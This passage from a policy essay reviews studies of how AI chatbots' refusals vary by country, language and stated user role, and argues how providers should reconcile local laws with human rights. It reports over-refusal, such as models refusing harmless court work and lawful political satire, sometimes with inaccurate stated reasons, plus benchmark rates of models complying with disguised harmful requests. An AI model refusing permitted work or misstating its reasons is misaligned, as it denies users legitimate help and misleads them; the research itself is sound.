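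Comparing one model with itself avoids that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50 percent of its replies about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35 percent when they came from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. No obvious law explains this order. The researchers sent each query only once and picked half of each sample at random, so different locations may have received partly different questions. They also singled out this example, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

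A VPN changes the network address but not the account's billing country, so these tests could have missed a rule based on billing country. Separately, the researchers ran Qwen 2.5 on their own server and told it the user's location, which made no significant difference to its moderation rate.

Language had a larger effect than location. Models moderated 33.8 percent of their replies to Zulu prompts, 27.6 percent to German ones and 22.4 percent to Portuguese ones. German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3 percent, about twice the English rate. An appendix seems to reverse the order of German and Zulu, so that ranking is uncertain. The researchers suggest that strict German content rules and a shortage of Zulu training data could explain the results, but they tested neither idea.

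The largest gaps were between providers. On the statements about sexuality chosen for Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4 percent of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9 percent. On those about religion in China, DeepSeek's hosted model moderated 41.4 percent and GPT-4o-mini moderated 1.7 percent. The downloaded copy of DeepSeek moderated only about 24 percent on the same statements, which suggests that the hosted service had an extra filter. This evidence is weak, though, because the paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about which version moderated more overall.

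Models refused 21.8 percent of sexual content outright, the highest rate of any category, compared with 8.5 percent for hate speech. The share they moderated rises to 42.5 percent when evasive replies are included. The category had 120 items, including a question about where to find prostitutes in Cuba, and the models replied only in text, so these rates can't be applied to image generators or to requests for non-consensual intimate images. Providers have since replaced most of these models.

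### The country a request is about

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) varied the country in the request while keeping the user's location and language fixed. In March 2026, the Board's researchers sent ten models English requests from Australia about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. They repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 replies. One of the models was made by Meta, which funds the Board through an independent trust and whose content decisions the Board reviews.

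Two of the seven request types asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Models refused 34 percent of these requests when the target was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They refused 14 percent when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US. In this second group, the refusal rate averaged across the ten models was about 24 percent for Taiwan and 11 percent for the other four, perhaps because models associate Taiwan with disputes over China.

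The table shows how many of five requests for a flyer criticising a named leader three of the models refused.

| Leader's jurisdiction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US | 0 | 0 | 0 |

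Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five requests about the king of Cambodia. But other models refused at about the same rate for both groups of countries. GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent of requests for criticism in the freer group and 24 percent in the restrictive one, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in either. A developer can evidently build a capable model that doesn't treat these countries differently.

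Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand and mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. DeepSeek-V3 replied that a flyer against the Saudi government could violate Saudi law, and Llama 4 Maverick replied that criticising government leaders could be illegal in China. But these may not be the real reasons, since some models claimed a general policy against criticising world leaders, then wrote a flyer criticising Donald Trump.

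The Oversight Board has stronger evidence that refusal rates differ than it has for its conclusion that models are extending repressive laws to users in free countries. The flyer requests placed the protest in the country concerned, where local law would apply to anyone handing out the flyer. A model might therefore refuse because the protesters could be arrested, not because it applies that country's law to users elsewhere. Several refusals mentioned that danger, and models generally refused flyers more often than limericks. Requesting a flyer for a protest in Australia against the same leaders would help show which explanation is right.

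The difference between the two groups of countries also mostly disappeared for other tasks. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about leaders 41 percent of the time in both groups. They refused requests to justify or satirise violence 94 percent of the time in the freer group and 92 percent in the restrictive one.

### A study that found no difference

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) conclude that "refusal distributions do not differ across countries", which seems to contradict the Board. They gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. The other half adapted topics sensitive in China, such as Tibetan independence, to other countries, including France, Italy and Russia.

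Their own results don't fully support that conclusion. In the same section, they report that models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often, and a footnote describes the differences between countries as statistically significant. They found that each model's general tendency was consistent across countries. Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 63 percent of all the prompts, refused a lot for every country, and Mixtral 8x7B, which refused about 20 percent, refused relatively little for every country. Models can be consistent in this way even if every one of them refuses more for China than for France.

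Differences in the models and prompts could also have produced different results. Six of the seven models that Yadav and colleagues tested had open weights, and most came from earlier generations than the Board's. The Board changed only the names in a fixed request, whereas Yadav and colleagues had a language model rewrite each topic for a new country. A Chinese controversy moved to Italy may become milder or less plausible, so the prompts may not have been equally provocative. Many of their prompts were questions, while the Board found its gap only when it asked for a flyer or a poem.

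The Board's design is better for measuring the effect of the country named because its requests match each other more closely. Together, the studies suggest that some models refuse more often when a request concerns an authoritarian state, though how much more depends on the model and the task.

### Korean requests

How often models fail to refuse harmful requests can also vary by country. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models for ten countries, each in its main language. For each country they used 450 disguised harmful requests that referred to local institutions and crimes, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave harmful help, even if only partial. Attacks on ten leading models succeeded 52.8 percent of the time for South Korea and 34.5 percent for the United States. Only the United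 Arab Emirates had a higher rate than South Korea, at 57.0 percent.

Another test used 100 ordinary requests per country, each containing a detail that would cause offence or legal trouble there. The table's last column shows how often models noticed the detail in the Korean version.

| Model | Attack success, South Korea | Attack success, US | Korean sensitivities noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 29.1% | 88.0% |
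| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 30.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 40.4% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 38.9% | 3.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 88.0% |
| K-EXAONE (Korean) | 45.6% | Not tested | 30.0% |
| Solar Open (Korean) | 32.0% | Not tested | 23.2% |

A model's knowledge of South Korea evidently did not protect it against harmful requests in Korean. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more Korean sensitivities than any other model but helped with more than three in five of the attacks. Korean developers' models had no clear advantage either. Solar Open's attack success rate looks fairly good, but another 33.1 percent of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and it properly refused only about 35 percent of the requests.

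Choi and colleagues cannot tell whether the Korean results reflect the country or the language, because they tested South Korea only in Korean. They also kept only requests that had worked on one of three older models from OpenAI or Google. This selection may make those companies' newer models look worse than Anthropic's.

Pornographic deepfakes were one of 50 topics for each country and made up nine of the 450 requests. A provider therefore can't use the Korean average to judge how well a model refuses requests that violate Article 14-2.

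*KSAFE-MM* (2026) uses 14,135 Korean samples to test models that accept both pictures and text, measuring over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. It reports that tests of risks specific to South Korea exposed weaknesses that translated tests often missed. A provider that checks its Korean safeguards only with translated American requests may therefore overestimate them.

### When the user states a legal role

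Lawyers often have to keep case files off outside servers, so some run small models on their own computers. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested how such models respond when users explain who they are. They gave four open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as violence, sex and crime, with and without an opening statement that the user worked for a national supreme court. The paper expands on *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*.

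| Model | English, no role → court role | French, no role → court role | German, no role → court role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model except Qwen. The weaker effect in German came mostly from Apertus, while Llama's increase was slightly larger in German. Claiming to be a defence lawyer had a similar effect, though the researchers tested this only in English. Sexual topics produced some of the largest increases. In French, Llama refused 9 percent of harmless sexual requests without the court role and 56 percent with it.

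The researchers repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, asking the models to extract key information. In English, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8 to 69.0 percent when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. In French, Apertus's rate rose from 1.1 to 19.3 percent. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing in any language, with or without the claim, so a court could avoid most of these refusals by choosing a different model.

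*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports the same effect in cybersecurity, where models refused defenders more often when they said they had authorisation. It suggests that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to distrust claims of authority because attackers often make false ones. Neither study established the cause.

Police officers and staff at hotlines that take reports of abuse images could face the same problem because they work with similar documents, though Kucherenko and colleagues did not test them. A hotline worker who asks a small model to summarise a victim's report might get a refusal because she has explained her job, and so might a lawyer preparing a deepfake victim's complaint. The law often permits people in these jobs to handle such material.

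These organisations should test a model on their own documents, with and without the role, before relying on it. If the role adds nothing to the task, staff can leave it out. A hosted provider could verify the organisation when it opens an account and apply different settings to that account. This would be better than trusting every claimed role, since anyone can type that they are a police officer. An organisation that runs its own model already controls who can log in, so it can adjust the model for its staff.

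### Refusal rates and the applicable law

None of these studies measured whether a refusal matched the statute that applied to the user, and a refusal rate alone can't show this. Suppose half of 100 requests are unlawful where the user lives. A model that refuses exactly those 50 and a model that refuses 50 at random both have a refusal rate of 50 percent, but the second would help with about 25 unlawful requests and refuse about 25 lawful ones.

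Choi and colleagues included 25 scenarios per country about local laws, such as limits on photography or online speech. The ten leading models noticed the legal problem 56.3 percent of the time on average, but this doesn't measure whether they correctly decided when to refuse. *SafeWorld*, described earlier, did check whether models gave the right type of response, but against AI-written guidelines instead of statutes.

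A direct test would use requests that are lawful in one country and unlawful in another. For example, researchers could use accounts in Indonesia, where the pornography law covers erotic writing, and in England, where it is generally lawful, to ask for an erotic story about fictional adults. They would keep the wording and language the same and change only the network address, billing country and other signs of location. Lawyers in each country would decide beforehand whether each request is lawful and mark unsettled cases separately. The researchers would report how often the model helped with unlawful requests and how often it refused lawful ones.

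Image generators need to be tested the same way, because the studies described here scored only written replies. CBS News tested Grok with only one reporter, but a larger test could include consenting adults in several countries.

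## Which refusals should follow local law

Such a test could show whether a model follows the law where each user lives, but not whether it should. A provider has four main options: follow the law where the user is, apply the strictest law everywhere, apply its own ethical standard everywhere, or keep a common minimum and check any additional national rule against human rights law. The table shows how each option would handle three requests: a sexual deepfake of a real woman without her consent, a sexual drawing of a fictional minor that nobody could mistake for a photograph, and a satirical poem about a king.

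| Option | Deepfake of a real woman | Drawing of an invented minor | Poem about a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law where the user is | Refused in Seoul; possible in Toronto for private use | Refused in England; possible in Japan | Refused in Thailand; written in England |
| Strictest law everywhere | Refused everywhere | Refused everywhere | Refused everywhere |
| Company's own standard | Probably refused everywhere | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
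| Common minimum plus human rights test | Refused everywhere | Refused everywhere, by the provider's choice | Written, unless local law leaves no alternative |

### Following the law where the user is

The best argument for following local law is that, in a democracy, the public has more say over it than over an AI company's policies. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They argue that democratic lawmakers work in public and answer to voters, and that courts give reasons for their decisions. AI companies mostly write their policies with little public input. Law also lets people who will never agree on whether something is immoral settle whether it is allowed. When parliament changes the law, the rule for the AI system changes too, without anyone having to persuade a company.

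This argument is convincing when the people affected all live under the same law, as with most pornography about invented adults. It is less convincing for the deepfake, because the user may be in Toronto and the woman in Seoul. Kolt and colleagues note that a system could instead follow the law of the place where the affected people live, but a provider can't tell from a photograph where someone lives.

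The poem is a harder problem. Kolt and colleagues limit their argument to democratic societies under the rule of law, and a ban on mocking the ruler removes one way people could get such a law changed. They also describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for AI behaviour, since the law leaves many harmful acts unregulated.

### Applying the strictest law everywhere

A provider that applies the strictest law everywhere doesn't need to know where anyone is. A woman in Seoul gets the same protection from a user in Toronto as from her neighbour, which matters because sexual images of her can reach her employer from any country.

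For the poem, however, it would apply Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy worldwide, including to people in Chile and England, who never voted for it. It would also reward the governments that censor most, since any state could extend its censorship to the whole world by passing the harshest law. Some models may already have a milder version of this effect. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who might get less help with materials for a protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, although the protest is legal where they live.

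A defender of the approach could limit it to sexual images, where strict laws usually protect someone. That would be sensible, but the provider would then need a principle for choosing which laws should apply worldwide.

### Applying one ethical standard

Legislatures are often slow to ban harmful conduct. In England, making a fake nude of a colleague without her consent only became a specific offence in February 2026, though it wronged her just as much before then. An AI company with its own standard could have refused such requests years earlier.

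In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a universal standard for AI that does not cover every moral question. They want developers to train models for competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Models would still adapt to local language and customs, and on questions where neither side is plainly right, such as how much weight to give family duty in career advice. But models would not adopt a view merely because most people in a country hold it. Kazeev and Phan point out that in some countries most adults believe children need physical punishment, and that fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable.

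They use "lawfulness" to mean rules that apply predictably and equally, not obedience to every statute. Their standard therefore rules out helping someone bribe an official, but it gives little guidance on the drawing, which needn't be inaccurate, dishonest or illegal. A company would have to add its own view of what is harmful, and people could reasonably object that nobody elected it to decide that for them.

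OpenAI has made a similar objection, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Companies' existing rules don't inspire much confidence either. The Future of Free Speech reviewed eight AI providers and found that their restrictions on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague and not tied to explicit legitimate aims. None of the eight disclosed its training datasets or reinforcement learning process, which shape much of what a model refuses.

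Kazeev and Phan reply that a democratic process can produce bad norms, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. This is true, but users can't repeal a company's policy the way voters can repeal a bad law. They propose publishing each version of the standard with reasons and letting outsiders challenge it. That would help, although the company would still decide whether a challenge succeeds.

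### A common minimum and a human rights test

The provider refuses the deepfake in every country because non-consensual sexual images of real people belong in the common minimum. Before turning a country's restriction outside that minimum into a refusal, the provider checks whether the restriction is compatible with human rights law.

The usual standard comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds, including images and deeply offensive material. Article 19(3) allows restrictions only if they meet three conditions. *General comment No. 34* (2011), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions.

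- Legality: the restriction must be in a law that people can find and that is precise enough for them to know how to behave. It must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts.
- Necessity: the restriction must be able to achieve its aim, must be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and must be proportionate. The state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

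The state has to justify the restriction, and the committee doesn't give it a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that some human rights courts allow national authorities.

The treaty binds states, not companies, and not every state has joined. China has signed but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia is not a party. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when national requirements conflict with them, but the principles are not binding. A provider therefore chooses whether to use the test, just as it would choose its own ethical standard. The treaty has the advantage that states negotiated it and anyone can check the provider's reasoning against the text.

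### Applying the test to a possession offence

The general comment doesn't discuss possession offences, so readers have to infer how its general rules apply to them. Article 19 covers receiving ideas as well as spreading them, which suggests that states must also justify a ban on keeping a picture.

South Korea's offence of possessing a sexual deepfake of a real adult probably meets the legality condition. The statute is public, the picture must show a real person, and the Supreme Court has made possession depend on knowing what the file is. The statute's phrase "sexual desire or shame" is less precise, but most deepfakes that reach court are plainly sexual. The offence also has a legitimate aim, because the person shown has a right to privacy and reputation.

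Necessity is harder to establish, because Florida's narrower offence shows that a less intrusive law is possible. But Florida's offence requires intent to promote the image maliciously, and police would often learn of that intent only once the image was online, when the victim could no longer get it back. This seems to justify Korea's broader rule, at least for ordinary collectors. It does not justify punishing a journalist who keeps a file as evidence, so an offence with a specific defence for such journalists would pass the necessity test more easily.

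The result is different for the drawing. England's offence of possessing certain sexual drawings of imaginary children is fairly precise, but the drawing violates no particular child's rights, so the state would have to rely on protecting children in general or on public morals. Under the general comment, a restriction based on morals must not derive from a single tradition, and many traditions disapprove of these drawings. The state would also have to show a direct connection between the drawings and a threat, which research has not established.

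A prison sentence for privately owning a drawing is therefore doubtful under this test. But the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors a different treaty, encouraged states in 2019 to extend their laws to depictions of children who do not exist.

A provider doesn't have to settle that disagreement, because a refusal is much less serious than prison and needs less justification. A hosted service can reasonably keep the drawing in its common minimum, since delivering it would be a crime for someone in several large markets and a model that draws such pictures may also be able to make realistic ones. The refusal should cover only sexual depictions. A survivor's account or a serious novel about abuse has real value, so a provider would need a much better reason to refuse it.

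### Applying the test to a ban on criticising officials

Thailand's lèse-majesté law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison. It is vague about where criticism ends and insult begins. It may meet the second condition, since protecting someone's reputation is a legitimate aim, but it clearly fails the third. The UN Human Rights Committee says that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism and that an insult to a public figure is not enough by itself to justify a penalty. It also says that penalties should not be heavier merely because of who was insulted, and that prison is never an appropriate punishment for defamation.

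A provider should therefore write the poem for users outside Thailand, including Thai speakers who live abroad. The answer is less simple for users in Thailand, where the law applies and the police could arrest any staff the company has there. If only the person who publishes the poem is at risk, a warning would respect her choice better than a refusal.

If Thai law also binds the provider, the best available guide is Kazeev and Phan's distinction between laws that require a company to leave something out and laws that require it to assert something false. They expect companies to obey laws that require omissions, as search engines do with the EU's "right to be forgotten", but to read the requirement as narrowly as the law allows and tell users about it. When a law requires a false statement, a model can usually decline to discuss the topic. If the state also forbids silence, the developer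 has to obey or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan observe that developers have done both.

Korea's 90-day ban on realistic election deepfakes is harder to judge than lèse-majesté. Protecting the right to vote is a legitimate aim, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state may restrict opinion polls immediately before an election, citing a case from Korea. But the committee also warns against rules that impede political debate. The ban has no exception for satire, and Korea allows labelled fakes for the rest of the year, so a total ban for 90 days seems unlikely to be the least intrusive option. A provider should still apply the ban in Korea, since users there risk prison, but has no reason to extend it to cartoons, other periods or people in other countries.

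### Should the model judge the rule?

Company lawyers could do this analysis before the model is deployed, or the model could do it whenever a user asks for something a rule forbids. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, argue that models should at least take into account whether a rule deserves compliance. They study requests that do involve breaking a rule, but an indefensible one, whereas most research on over-refusal concerns harmless requests that look dangerous.

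Pattison and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a rule may not deserve compliance. The body that imposed it may lack authority, the rule may be unjust or absurd, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the user may have a good reason for an exception. A model that refuses in all these cases treats a censor's order like a fair safety rule. They also worry that public knowledge about bad rules will stop growing if people who used to share advice on open forums now ask chatbots that refuse.

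The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help getting round rules made by 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Some requests concerned fair rules and served as a comparison. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend a supposedly bad rule, or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 then classified the replies without being told which model had written them, and two human reviewers closely agreed with its judgements about whether a reply helped.

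The models declined 75.4 percent of the 19,430 requests about bad rules. They helped with the other 24.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent of requests about fair rules, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Danger explains only part of the refusals. The researchers' filter marked 57.4 percent of the bad-rule requests as needing knowledge that could be harmful in itself, but the models also declined 59.6 percent of the bad-rule requests it didn't mark.

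Reasoning about whether the rule was defensible appeared in 57.5 percent of the replies about bad rules, but the models often refused anyway. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with such reasoning too readily. The headline figure of 75.4 percent for declining includes replies that sent the user to a lawyer or a complaints office instead of explaining how to break the rule. Readers who consider such a referral a decent answer will find the figure less alarming.

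The main objection is that models can't judge whether a rule is legitimate reliably enough to act on that judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58.0 percent of requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate in the study, but it also helped with 33.5 percent of requests to evade fair ones. If one in ten real requests concerned a bad rule, then out of 1,000 requests Grok 4 would help with 58 about bad rules and about 302 about fair ones. Five out of six people it helped would be evading a fair rule. For the average model in the study, the share would be about three in five. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a model would need to be far better at telling bad rules from fair ones before a provider could rely on its judgement.

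The experiment also used only obvious injustices, whereas most laws that trouble a provider, such as Korea's possession offence, are contested. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) concludes that current models can't be assumed to handle conflicts between rights consistently across languages, question formats and framings. A model might therefore accept a contested restriction when the user writes in Korean but reject it when the user writes in English.

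Kolt and colleagues warn that if AI systems picked which laws to follow, the law would apply less equally and predictably, which could erode the rule of law. Yet they think a well-designed system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. Both points are right, and they favour having people judge contested laws in advance and publish their decisions, while leaving the model some freedom to refuse extreme orders.

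None of this helps the man who wants the deepfake. He could say that the law against it is illegitimate, but the reason to refuse is the harm to the woman in the picture, which would be the same without the law. The argument of *Blind Refusal* applies much better to the poem, where the rule is the only reason to refuse.

### Can a country rule loosen a refusal?

So far, country-specific rules have mostly added refusals. Some people think they should only add refusals, because a provider that lifts them wherever the law is lenient could end up with no common minimum. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance comes close to this position, since complying with the law usually means withholding content.

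But whether a rule loosens or tightens a policy depends on the provider's default. Refusing sexual images of invented adults by default and allowing them in 30 countries has the same effect as allowing them by default and refusing them outside those countries, so it would be odd to permit one policy and forbid the other. The two differ only when the provider doesn't know where the user is, because the default then applies. The provider can choose that default with the decision rule described earlier.

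The refusals that no country can change matter more. A lenient law should not lift the refusal to make the deepfake, because the woman it depicts has just as much reason to object. Japan's narrower statute should not lift the refusal to make the drawing either. A law that permits something doesn't oblige a company to supply it, and if a government did order a provider to drop a refusal that belongs to the common minimum, the provider would have a good reason to leave the country.

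Providers are often right to loosen refusals that go beyond the common minimum. A provider that is cautious about realistic fakes of politicians could allow labelled satire in countries that protect it. It could also relax some refusals only for certain organisations, such as testers with legal authority to check a model's safeguards.

### What the provider owes the people affected

A user who gets a refusal needs to know whether it comes from a law or from company policy. If it comes from Thai law, she can seek a change in the law or ask a court to review it. If it comes from company policy, she can complain to the company or use a different model. The Oversight Board wants notices to distinguish between legal restrictions, company policy, formal government requests and informal government pressure, and to name the country and the restriction. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it had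 removed their posts because of a government request, so such notices are feasible.

The notice should come from the software that applied the rule, because the Board's tests showed that a model's own explanation can be unreliable. Where a law forbids the provider from notifying an individual, Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing a general description of each country's legal limits.

Providers should also publish the demands they receive from governments, because the governments may not disclose them. Asare-Kyei (2026) reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Oversight Board, of which she is a member, filed freedom of information requests in five countries in the summer of 2026 about official pressure on AI companies. All five countries declined the requests.

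An appeal about a wrong location or a misclassified picture needs only a correction or a quick human review. A complaint that a country rule is unjustified should go to people who can change the rule, preferably including some from outside the company. The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and AI providers could set up a similar body for their country rules.

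The woman in the deepfake also needs a way to complain, even though she may never have used the service. She will usually learn about the picture only after the safeguard has failed, and she can't appeal a decision she wasn't told about. The provider should let her report the picture without opening an account and tell her what action it has taken. It should also block further requests that use her name or photograph, if she agrees to let the provider keep the data needed to recognise them.
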